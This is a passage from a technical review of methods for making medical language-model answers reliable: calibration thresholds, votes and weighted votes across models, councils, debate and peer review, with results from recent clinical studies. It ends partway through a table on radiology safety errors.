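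An average can also hide a group of cases in which the probability is wrong. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and gets exactly 80% right. Its calibration error is zero, but every wrong answer confuses minutes with hours. A nurse setting up an infusion would need to know that. Boie and colleagues found differences of this kind between specialties, with the six models' average calibration error ranging from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

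A model update can make the threshold less effective at filtering out wrong answers, even if the new model is better. According to Wienholt and colleagues' results, if a hospital had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and kept its threshold of 0.3, accuracy over all the questions would have risen by 3 points. But the number of wrong answers that passed the filter would have doubled, from 79 to 158, because GPT-4.1's answers agreed more often. Changing the temperature could have a similar effect.

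The remedy is to collect new reference cases locally. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how much such cases help, using nine confidence scores on five open models that answer questions about medical images. None of the scores was the vote share over repeated answers, but the statistical problem is the same. The aim was to accept answers without review while keeping the error rate among the accepted answers below 20%.

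A hospital with no local cases might accept every answer with a score of at least 0.8. When the researchers tried this with two scores, the error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of the 28 combinations of score, model and question set in which any answers passed. When they instead chose the threshold that just met the target on local reference cases, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 combinations, because a threshold fitted that closely to one sample meets the target partly by luck. With a statistical safety margin added, the error rate exceeded 20% in only 1 of 20 combinations.

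The margin reduces the number of questions that models can answer without review. On one set of radiology questions, with about 1,000 local cases, each of the three most accurate models could still answer roughly half of the questions without review. On a set of pathology questions, a single threshold for all five models allowed no answers without review, whichever score was used, even with about 3,000 local cases.

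Even if every accepted reference answer is correct, a hospital needs 59 of them to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, it needs 299 if all are correct, or 473 if one is wrong.

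## Combining answers from different models

A model that has learned a wrong drug dose will probably repeat it however often a doctor asks. Another model may have learned the right one, which is the main reason for combining answers from different models. Researchers first tested this idea with physicians. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) pooled several physicians' independent diagnoses of cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit cases for other doctors to diagnose. The researchers matched different names for the same disease by hand. Pooled diagnoses were more accurate than individual ones, and the first few physicians added to the pool improved accuracy the most.

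Software now does the matching. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, published in PNAS in June 2025, used cases from the same platform and added language models to the pool.

### How different the errors are

Pooling answers works best when the models make different mistakes. Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, expect models to complement each other because they differ in training text, design and training goals. But developers use much of the same public text and similar methods, and some train their models on other models' output. Two of the four models that Kruse and colleagues combined were Qwen models, one of which the company DeepSeek had retrained on answers from its own model.

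Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, measured how much errors overlap among six models that interpret chest radiographs. The phi coefficient, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide, averaged 0.46 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.82. The highest value was for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, a small open model, so choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee different errors. Some of the overlap came from the questions, though. When asked for a list of possible diagnoses, each of the five text-generating models made an error in more than 96% of its answers, which makes their errors coincide whatever their training.

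Models' errors resemble each other more than they resemble physicians' errors. In the PNAS study, two models chose the same first diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was largest when both diagnoses were wrong. Because models share errors in this way, combining five of them provides fewer than five independent opinions.

### Rules for combining

The simplest rule is a vote in which each model counts equally. It works well when the models are about equally good. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, make independent errors and are correct 90%, 70% and 70% of the time. The majority answer is correct only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the best one.

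An accuracy-weighted vote can prevent this. For independent voters and two equally likely answers, the best weight for a model with accuracy $p$ is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives the best model a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.85 each. The two weaker models have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can never outvote the best one. The weighted vote is therefore right 90% of the time, the same as the best model alone, but it costs more to run.

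When each model gives a ranked list of diagnoses, software can merge the lists. The PNAS study used the same rule as Barnett and colleagues, in which a diagnosis earns 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. If model $j$ has the weight $w_j$ and puts diagnosis $d$ in place $r_j(d)$, the total is

$$S(d) = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{r_j(d)}$$

A model that doesn't list the diagnosis adds nothing. Here are three invented lists for a patient with sudden chest pain:

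| Diagnosis | Place in A's list | Place in B's list | Place in C's list | Score, equal weights | Score, B counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1 | – | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Torn aorta | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| Pericarditis | – | 3 | – | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A vote on first choices would have dropped the torn aorta, which no model ranked first. The merged list keeps it in third place with either set of weights. First place is less secure, because doubling model B's weight moves pulmonary embolism above heart attack.

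The PNAS researchers learned the weights from cases with known diagnoses. Each model started with a weight of 1 and gained more for a correct answer when more of the other models were wrong. With three models, a model that alone was right gained 2/3. If two were right, each gained 1/3, and if all three were right, none gained any.

### Five models and their physician colleagues

The researchers asked five models, all now superseded (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large), for the five most probable diagnoses in each of 2,133 cases. Physicians on the platform had already submitted 40,762 lists of diagnoses for the same cases. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest, then repeated this with 50 different splits.

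The merged list from all five models had the correct diagnosis among its top five more often than any single model's list did. This also held in each of the five most common specialties. The merged list's first diagnosis was correct more often than that of four of the models, and about as often as the best model's. A doctor who wants a list of possibilities to consider would therefore have benefited from combining the models, but a system that acts on the first diagnosis would have done about as well with the best model alone.

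Adding physicians helped more consistently. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding one physician's list improved every model, and it also improved the combination of all five. The reason is how often one side listed a correct diagnosis that the other had missed:

| Who missed the correct diagnosis | Who was asked next | How often they listed it |
|---|---|---|
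| One model | One physician | 30–38% |
| One model | Five physicians together | 55–65% |
| One physician | One model | 31–51% |
| Five physicians together | One model | 17–32% |

The pooled answers of five physicians included the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases, compared with 46% to 66% for the five models individually. But replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models made the group more accurate.

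These gains are probably larger than a clinic would see. The platform's editors may favour instructive cases over routine ones, and the researchers treat the improvement as an upper bound. Software combined the lists afterwards and no physician saw a model's answer, so the study can't show whether a doctor would follow good advice or be misled by bad advice.

### Twelve models against the best one

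Newer models gave a less favourable result. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, November 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions in September. A plain vote of all twelve scored 88.0%. The best single model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored 88.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, and the vote cost 10.2 times as much. Almost half of the vote's cost came from two MedGemma models, which the researchers had to buy from a separate provider. Without those two, the vote would still have cost about 5.5 times as much as Qwen alone.

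Some smaller committees did better. Nananukul and Kejriwal tried every combination, and the best committee of four scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the price of Qwen. But there are 495 ways to choose four models from twelve, and they picked the best one on the same questions they used to score it, so part of its 1.1-point lead is luck. They present its score as a ceiling on what any method of choosing a committee could achieve. Voting among the six smaller models scored 85.1%, while the best of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 86.8% on its own.

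The format probably explains part of the difference from the PNAS study. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so models that err will often pick the same one. All twelve models missed 107 of the questions, and no vote could have corrected those. Wrong diagnoses written as free text can scatter over the more than 83,000 disorders in the terminology that the PNAS researchers used, while correct ones accumulate. A list of five can also include a diagnosis that only one or two models ranked high, whereas a vote selects only one answer.

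The best single model is the right comparison for the vote, because a vote can easily beat the average of its members, and a hospital that could afford all twelve models could instead buy only the best. But it is hard to know which model is best. Qwen's 88.3% is also slightly inflated, because Qwen was the best of twelve on these particular questions. A hospital that had instead chosen GPT-5.6 Luna or one of the two DeepSeek models would have scored between 86.8% and 87.9%, just below the vote. A vote of many models therefore protects against choosing the second-best model, but it is poor value at these prices. DeepSeek V4 Flash was only 1.5 points less accurate than Qwen, at a seventh of the price.

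A fair test needs two sets of cases. Researchers should use the first to choose the best single model, the committee, the weights and any voting threshold, then keep these fixed and compare the committee with that model on the second set, patient by patient. It would also make sense to include the best model run several times at the same cost as the committee, since otherwise a benefit of asking more often could look like a benefit of asking different models.

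### Choosing models case by case

A fixed group of models includes the weaker ones on every question. Kruse and colleagues designed MUSE to choose a subset of models for each patient, based on how much the models disagree. It handles yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient will stay in hospital for at least three days. Each model answers ten times, and MUSE uses the share of "yes" answers as that model's probability.

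MUSE measures disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are two probabilities of "yes", $m$ is their midpoint and $H$ is the entropy described in the previous section, then

$$JS(p, q) = H(m) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. The "greedy" version of MUSE starts with the most confident estimate (the one furthest from 50%) and adds the others in order of confidence. After each addition, it computes the average divergence between the estimates chosen so far and their mean. It stops when a new estimate would raise that average by more than a set tolerance. Its prediction is the mean of the estimates it has kept.

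Suppose four models estimate the risk as 95%, 90%, 80% and 30%, and the tolerance is 0.04:

| Estimates | Mean | Average divergence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90% | 92.5% | 0.002 | – |
| 95%, 90%, 80% | 88.3% | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 95%, 90%, 80%, 30% | 73.8% | 0.062 | 0.055 |

The fourth estimate exceeds the tolerance, so MUSE leaves it out and predicts 88.3%. A plain average of all four would give 73.8%. The actual method uses many resampled estimates from each model and keeps at least a set number of them. A second, "conservative" version also accounts for how uncertain each estimate is.

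Leaving out the dissenter is sensible if that model is wrong about this patient. If it is right, MUSE has removed the only warning and made the prediction more extreme. Kruse and colleagues tested the method on intensive-care records from MIMIC with small open models that were already modest in 2025. The table compares the greedy version with a plain average of the models, and gives the highest AUROC of the two best single models:

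| Prediction | AUROC: single model | AUROC: plain average | AUROC: MUSE | Calibration error: plain average | Calibration error: MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of 3 days or more | 0.578 | 0.539 | 0.615 | 0.070 | 0.124 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.591 | 0.584 | 0.605 | 0.033 | 0.350 |
| Death in hospital | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.596 | 0.023 | 0.024 |

MUSE ranked patients better than the plain average for length of stay, but its calibration was worse on all three tasks, especially for long stays. This doesn't fit the abstract's claim that MUSE improves calibration over simple ensembles. For deaths, one model's token probabilities ranked patients much better than any combination did, but they were very badly calibrated (calibration error 0.477). The plain average's results should also be treated with caution, because its Brier score of 0.41 for three-day stays is hard to reconcile with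 its low calibration error.

MUSE can't create a signal that its member models lack. When Kruse and colleagues used it to predict high blood fats on another dataset, the four models had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.53, and the combination had an AUROC of 0.33, well below chance.

### How many models must agree

With a list of possible findings, users can choose how many models must mention a finding before the system reports it. Wang and Li tested this on 856 chest radiographs. Their six models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the reference was a set of 12 abnormalities that software had extracted from the radiologists' reports. The last column follows from the published rates:

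| Models that must mention a finding | Absent findings reported | Present findings missed | Share present among findings with exactly this many mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 12.4% | 13% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 30.0% | 27% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 53.0% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 72.7% | about 60% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 80.8% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 85.1% | 100% |

In a hundred of these radiographs, about 160 of the findings would be present and about 1,040 absent. Requiring at least two models to report a finding, instead of one, would remove roughly 190 false findings and miss 28 more real ones, or about seven false findings removed per extra miss. Requiring three instead of two would remove fewer than three per extra miss, and requiring four instead of three would remove only 1.5.

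The right threshold depends on the finding. Reporting a collapsed lung that isn't there could lead a doctor to insert an unnecessary chest tube, while missing one could leave a patient struggling to breathe. A high threshold is also most likely to exclude rare findings, because few models mention them. When a patient had a collapsed lung, the models missed it 71% of the time. A hospital could require three models to mention a common finding such as an enlarged heart but only one to mention a collapsed lung, provided a radiologist checks the image.

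Wang and Li report that requiring three of six models to mention a finding cut invented findings by 83.6%. Their baseline reports every finding that any of the models mentions, so it includes everything they invent. Each model alone must invent fewer findings than this baseline, so the improvement over the best single model must be smaller than 83.6%.

Weighting the votes improved the results modestly. When Wang and Li gave more weight to models whose stated confidence was better calibrated, the combined answer included 9.9% of absent findings and missed 35.8% of those present. An unweighted vote with the same false-positive rate, which would require a threshold between two and three mentions, would have missed about 42% of the findings present.

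### Why agreement between models can mislead

Suppose five models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the models err independently, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If all five agree, the odds that they are right are $4^5$ = 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

Now suppose that in some share $c$ of cases all five models rely on the same piece of training text and give the same answer, which is still right 80% of the time. In the other cases they err independently. The probability that a unanimous answer is correct is

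$$\frac{0.8c + 0.8^5(1-c)}{0.8c + 0.8^5(1-c) + 0.2c + 0.2^5(1-c)}$$

| Cases in which the models share one source | Unanimous answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 10% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 84.9% |
| All | 80.0% |

Even if the models share a source in only one case in ten, about 5% of their unanimous answers are wrong, around 50 times the rate calculated by assuming the models are independent. A hospital that relied on that calculation and accepted unanimous answers without review would be taking a far greater risk than it thought.

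In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) found this kind of overconfidence in practice. They tested Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each voter's error rates from the pattern of votes, then combines the votes as if the voters erred independently. When eleven language models voted on a reading comprehension test, the method's calibration error was 9.2%, compared with 2.0% for the plain vote share. On a second set of model votes, apparently on clinical questions, the errors were 17.1% and 9.2% respectively. Six of the eleven models were versions of Qwen, so that family could outvote all the others.

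Singer and colleagues did not test whether correlated errors caused the overconfidence, and their theory assumes independent voters. The arithmetic shows that correlated errors would cause overconfidence, but poor estimates of the error rates could also contribute.

The plain vote share can also underestimate how likely the majority is to be right. If a hundred independent models are each right 80% of the time on every question, about 80 of them will vote for the correct answer each time. The vote share will stay near 80%, although the majority is almost always right. If the hundred models are copies of each other, the vote share will be 100%, but the majority will be right only 80% of the time. The same vote share can therefore correspond to very different levels of accuracy, depending on how independent the models are.

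Reference cases can correct this without an estimate of the correlation. On the second set of votes, temperature scaling lowered Dawid–Skene's calibration error from 17.1% to 12.0%. Mixing its probabilities with the plain vote share before scaling lowered the error to 7.3%, because Dawid–Skene was too confident and the vote share was not confident enough. As with a single model, the correction needs refitting whenever a model changes.

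### Showing the minority's diagnoses

A combined answer does not show which models disagreed. Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026), in *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, propose showing the disagreement to the doctor. MEDLEY sends a case to more than 30 language models and sorts their diagnoses by the share of models that suggested them: primary (at least 30%), alternative (10% to 29%) and minority (fewer than 10%). It lists each diagnosis with the models that suggested it and what is known about their training.

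Abtahi and colleagues compare this to a tumor board, where a specialist can raise a possibility the others have overlooked. Their example is a man of Middle Eastern origin with chest pain, fatigue and recurring fever. Three models suggest common conditions, and a fourth, trained on data from the region, suggests familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease. A vote would discard that suggestion, but a doctor who saw it could order a genetic test. Having to weigh several answers may also make the doctor less tempted to trust the system too much.

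The radiograph results give this idea some support. When only one of the six models mentioned a finding, the finding was present about 13% of the time, compared with about 3% when none did. A lone mention is therefore weak evidence, but it can still justify a quick check for something dangerous.

Abtahi and colleagues' test can't show whether doctors would benefit. They used 12 invented cases, and they state that the results describe the models' behavior, not their accuracy. In six cases, the leading diagnosis differs from the disease the case is named after. For the case named after Wilson's disease, a disorder in which copper builds up in the body, the leading diagnosis was post-traumatic stress disorder, with 90% agreement. If the case names are the intended answers, these six cases are strong examples of why dissenting answers matter even when the majority is confident. But some of the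 leading diagnoses could be complications of the named disease, such as a blood clot in the patient with Behçet's disease.

The test also casts doubt on labelling models by origin. In the familial Mediterranean fever case, European models mentioned the disease an average of 2.0 times each and American models 5.6 times. A doctor who gave the European models extra weight because Europe is closer to the Mediterranean would have been misled. A record of how often each model had been right about such diseases would be a better guide.

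The greatest practical problem is the length of the combined list. For a patient with the kidney disease IgA nephropathy, the models produced 58 alternative diagnoses, some of them implausible. A merged list of five would be manageable but would leave out most of the diagnoses that only a minority of models suggested. The PNAS researchers suggest saving doctors' time in another way, by consulting a second physician only when the first disagrees with the models or feels unsure.

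## Models that review and revise each other's answers

In a council, models read each other's answers and reasons before settling on a final answer, whereas a vote counts only the answers. Suppose three models assess the man with the torn aorta. Two diagnose a stroke and recommend drugs that prevent clotting, while the third diagnoses a torn aorta because his blood pressure differs between his arms. A vote would choose stroke by two to one. In a council, the first two models may read the third's reasoning, check the blood pressures in the record and change their diagnosis. But the third model may give up the correct diagnosis after reading two confident accounts of a stroke.

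Whether discussion improves accuracy depends on how often each of these happens. If a share $a$ of the answers is correct beforehand, and discussion corrects a share $r$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of the correct ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)r - as$$

If 80% of the answers start out correct, discussion helps when $r$ is more than 4 times $s$. The threshold rises to 19 times $s$ if 95% start out correct, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Discussion should therefore help weak models more than strong ones.

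### The steps of a council

Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, tested councils of four models on 100 written eye cases. Each council worked as follows:

1. Each model reads the case and, without seeing the others' work, gives a diagnosis, four alternatives and five next steps.
2. Software removes the models' names and sends all four answers to every model.
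3. Each model describes the strengths and weaknesses of every answer, including its own, and ranks them.
4. One member, the chair, reads the case, the answers and the reviews, and writes the final answer.

Some councils also have their members revise their answers. In *Collaborative intelligence in AI* (Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), five copies of GPT-4 answered exam questions. If they disagreed, another copy acted as facilitator. It summarised the arguments, asked a question about the point in dispute and put the exam question to all five again, repeating these steps until they agreed.

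One exam question was about how a healthy woman's reflexes change when she lies down. Three of the five copies answered that the pressure sensors in her neck arteries would become more active. The other two answered that the sensors' activity would fall or perhaps stay the same, because her body would keep her blood pressure steady. The facilitator asked whether steady blood pressure could really reduce the need for the sensors' activity. The exchange identified the point of physiology on which the copies differed, which a three-to-two vote would not have shown.

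### Better than the average member, but rarely the best

Misaghi and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2026. They built one council from flagship models, one from the same companies' faster and cheaper models, and one from open-source models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against experts' solutions and judged whether following each answer could harm the patient. The councils were more accurate than the average of their members by 4.25, 9.5 and 7.75 percentage points respectively. The comparison with the best member is less favourable:

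| | Flagship | Fast | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: average member | 90.8% | 86.5% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy: best member | 95% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 95% (GPT-5.2) | 92% (Kimi K2) |
| Accuracy: council | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| Harmful answers: average member | 22.5% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| Harmful answers: safest member | 7% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 9% (GPT-5.2) | 28% (Kimi K2) |
| Harmful answers: council | 10% | 16% | 22% |

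The flagship council and Gemini 3 Pro each solved four cases that the other got wrong. GPT-5.2 was safer alone than in its council, which gave a harmful answer in eight cases where GPT-5.2's answer was safe. The reverse happened once. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that weaker models in a council may dilute a strong model's answer.

The open-source council appears safer than any of its members, but this result depends on the judge. A second judge, o4-mini, found harm in 36% of the council's answers and 32% of those from one member, GLM 4.7.

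Like a vote across models, a council protects a hospital from relying on a poor model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave harmful answers in 55 of the 100 cases. But a council needs nine model calls per case, while each model tested alone had one. Misaghi and colleagues did not test nine answers from GPT-5.2, or a plain vote among the council's four members, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from the reviewing.

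Omissions, such as leaving out an urgent treatment, made up 60% of the councils' harmful answers and 45% of the individual models'. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that consensus may discard relevant findings that only some members mention. By their figures, however, about 10% of all council answers were harmful purely through omission, compared with 14% of individual answers. Omissions made up a larger share of the councils' harmful answers because harmful recommendations fell even more.

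### Correcting a wrong majority

Discussion and voting can be compared directly in the GPT-4 council. Its final answers, reached after discussion, were correct on 94.8% of 325 questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 91.7% for a majority vote over the first round of answers. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so both scores are out of date.

The copies initially disagreed on 65 of the questions in this analysis. Discussion corrected the majority answer on 10 of the 19 questions where it was wrong, and made it wrong on 2 of the 46 where it was right. In the formula, $r$ was 53% and $s$ was 4%, comfortably enough for discussion to help. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on only 12 questions where the majority answer changed between right and wrong.

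The vote also used less computation. It needed five answers, while discussing a disputed question took about three rounds, or roughly 15 answers plus the facilitator's work. A vote over 15 answers might have corrected some of the errors that discussion corrected.

Discussion helped the copies choose among answers they already had, but on the ten questions where no copy began with the correct answer, the council never reached it.

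### Scoring the reasoning

Reviewers' scores can also replace votes. In Zhan, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other*, five small models answered medical questions with written reasoning. Each model then scored all five responses from 0 to 5 for correctness and soundness, and the system adopted the answer with the highest combined score. The table gives the average accuracy over three sets of questions:

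| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B, the best single model | 77.7% | 1 |
| Vote among all five models | 75.4% | 5 |
| Peer review among all five models | 81.4% | 30 |

Zhan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure for peer review, 82.0%, compared with 78.9% for the best vote. But they got these figures by trying all 26 combinations of two or more models on the test questions and reporting the best ones, so the comparison that uses all five models is fairer.

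Part of peer review's advantage over voting probably comes from discounting weak models. DeepSeek-LLM-7B was right only 43.7% of the time, but in the vote its answer counted as much as any other model's. Reviewers gave its reasoning lower scores on average, so peer review was less likely to choose its answers. A vote weighted by each model's accuracy could achieve some of the same benefit with a sixth of the calls. Peer review also beat GPT-oss-20B alone by almost four points, but it used 30 times as many calls, and Zhan and colleagues did not test a vote over 30 answers from that model.

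### Checking an answer for consistency

Models can also review answers to judge how much confidence they deserve. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, gave one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the roles of four specialists. The specialists never read each other's answers. Instead, each one's reasoning goes through a check:

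1. The model turns the main factual claims in the reasoning into four questions.
2. It answers them once without the reasoning in view and once with it.
3. Software compares each pair of answers. If $C$ is the specialist's stated confidence and $I$ the share of pairs that don't match, the new score is $C(1-I)$.

A specialist with a confidence of 0.9 and one mismatch in four gets 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The system adds up the scores behind each option and chooses the highest total. Martinez tested this on 250 MedQA questions, selected mainly because the specialists disagreed on them:

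| Version | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 0.899 | 0.355 | 0.574 |
| One specialist, with the check | 54.4% | 0.424 | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists | 57.2% | 0.905 | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists, with the check | 59.2% | 0.569 | 0.091 | 0.630 |

The check produced most of the improvement in calibration, largely by lowering confidence. With one specialist, it turned overconfidence into underconfidence and did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better than before. Even the full system separated them only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.630.

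The software also compares answers crudely, by measuring how many words they share. It treats any overlap above 0.4 as a match. "The drug raises potassium" and "the drug lowers potassium" share two of their four distinct words, not counting "the", so their overlap is 0.5 and they count as a match despite contradicting each other.

On 250 MedMCQA questions, adding the check to the four specialists cut the calibration error from 0.433 to 0.176 but lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 44.0%. Martinez explains that a specialist can reason consistently from a false fact, earn a high score and override a correct majority. The full system also used about 16 times as many calls as one specialist, and Martinez leaves a comparison with voting at equal computation to future work.

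### How discussion spoils a correct answer

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined such discussions in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They ran six medical systems on six sets of questions, for a total of 14,400 cases, using models that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. A separate model read the discussions and flagged failures. Physicians confirmed about three quarters of the flagged failures in a sample, so the rates below are approximate.

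Models that discuss a case can adopt one another's mistakes. In 16.6% of cases, a model described something that the text or image did not support. In one pathology case, a model chose the correct option at first but mistook the label on the specimen for a surgical clamp and described the picture as an operation. The other models built on this description, and eventually all of them agreed on a wrong answer. A vote on the first answers would at least have counted that model's correct choice.

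Reviewers can prevent this by returning to the evidence. In another case, about a study of placing breathing tubes in patients in a helicopter, a reviewer pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two tubes that had gone into the gullet, and asked whether the study had measured anything besides successful placement. Such reviews seem uncommon. Participants repeated their initial views at some point in 98% of cases, though repeating a correct view does no harm.

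Models may also conform to a majority. In a radiology case, one participant correctly saw enlarged ventricles in the brain, but the final synthesis followed the two that called them normal. Zhu and colleagues found that a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority in 5.1% of all cases. The rate must be higher among cases that had a correct minority.

Conformity depends strongly on model size. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model faced seven peers, some or all of which gave a wrong answer. Small models adopted the wrong answer 27.8% of the time when no peer disagreed with it and 25.2% of the time when two did. The rate fell to 3.5% only when four of the seven disagreed. Small models therefore behaved much as if counting votes, which ordinary software can do with less computation. Large models adopted the wrong answer only 7.1% of the time even when no peer disagreed with it. Peer pressure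 may also do more harm than good. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites research in which wrong agreement among peers misled models more than correct agreement helped them.

A participant's job title can influence the synthesis, as a majority can. In 28.8% of cases, the synthesis accepted a claim because of the role of the participant that made it. For one pelvic scan, two specialists favoured one answer, but the synthesis chose the answer from the participant labelled "Radiology". All the participants in a discussion were copies of the same model, so the label didn't reflect any extra training in reading scans.

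The synthesis can hide disagreement from the doctor. In one cancer case, three participants chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes. The synthesis described this conflict as a difference in terminology. In the ophthalmology councils, the chair's instructions forbade any mention of the council. This kept the grading fair, but a doctor who read such an answer would not know whether one of the four models had objected.

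Consensus among models is weak evidence that their answer is right. In *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications*, a simulated team of GPT-5 specialists failed to agree in only 2 of 230 cases. The GPT-4 council's disagreement also fell to zero on questions it ultimately got wrong. How the models' answers split before discussion is therefore more informative, and a council could report that split alongside its final answer.

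### Discussion against equal computation

The best comparisons of debate and voting with equal computation come from outside medicine. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested debate with 23 small models on general questions. Three copies of a model exchanged answers over three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on the three tasks that left room for improvement. It had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers, and on one task the vote was 2.3 points better.

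Debate can also score higher than a vote. In *MADIAVE* (2025), which used GPT-4o to infer product attributes, debate scored 87.9% and a vote 86.7%, with ten calls each. But each call is longer in debate, because the models have to read the earlier answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that which method wins can depend on the size of the budget.

Clinical studies rarely give the methods they compare equal computation. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports consistent improvements on three sets of diagnostic cases, with substantial gains for weaker models, but its voting baseline used only three lines of reasoning, which probably took far less computation than the discussion between models.

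Other clinical studies found that discussion did not reliably beat a strong single model, even with more computation. Zhu and colleagues found that discussion improved scores for some combinations of model and question set, but many of the systems scored below a strong single model. *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro revised their answers to 48 cases after reading each other's. The group's first diagnosis was correct in 47 cases, compared with 46 for Claude alone. Its judgment of urgency was correct in 44, compared with 45 for Claude alone.

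*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) also examines the models' explanations, which a doctor may act on. It compares a single answer with a panel, a debate and a layered review, using four models on three clinical tasks. Collaboration improved the task score in 23 of 36 comparisons, against about 18 expected if it made no difference. The share of false or unsupported statements in the explanations clearly fell in 4 comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in 8, spread over the other three models. On exam questions, for example, debate raised the share from 29.7% to 35.1% for the small model Llama-3.2-3B.

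The difference may lie in how well a model can use criticism. When Jang and colleagues showed each model its own errors, GPT-5.4-mini removed about half of the statements that contradicted medical references, while Llama did not measurably improve.

They also replaced only the model that writes the final synthesis. When Llama wrote it from drafts by other copies of Llama, 14.8% of its statements on the exam questions contradicted the references. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote it from the same drafts, the figure fell to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini's rate working alone was 4.2%, so a hospital with access to it would not have needed the Llama drafts.

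## Errors that every answer shares

Voting, weighting and discussion all start from answers that models have already produced. If every answer contains the same mistake, these methods have no better answer to choose, and if most answers contain it, voting will usually select it. A radiology study measured how much error remains after voting and how much of that error could harm a patient.

### What voting left behind

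*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* introduced RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 text-based multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked an option as high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. One question describes a newborn with scimitar syndrome, in which a vein from the right lung drains into the wrong place. Two of the three wrong options are high-risk because they would change the surgeons' plans. The third is not high-risk because it names an overlapping condition that would not change her treatment.

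The study tested 34 open models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, under six conditions. It did not test closed models such as GPT or Claude. Given only the question and its options ("closed-book"), the models averaged 73.5% accuracy and chose a high-risk wrong option on 12.0% of questions. The 12.0% figure depends heavily on which radiologist decides what counts as high-risk. The first marked 33% of all options as high-risk and a second marked 69%, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves.

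Eight of the models also answered repeatedly, usually 20 times at a temperature of 0.7:

| Material in the prompt | Accuracy: one answer at temperature zero | Accuracy: average sampled answer | Accuracy: vote | High-risk errors: one answer | High-risk errors: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Retrieved articles | 80.8% | 80.4% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
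| Radiologist's explanation with a distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

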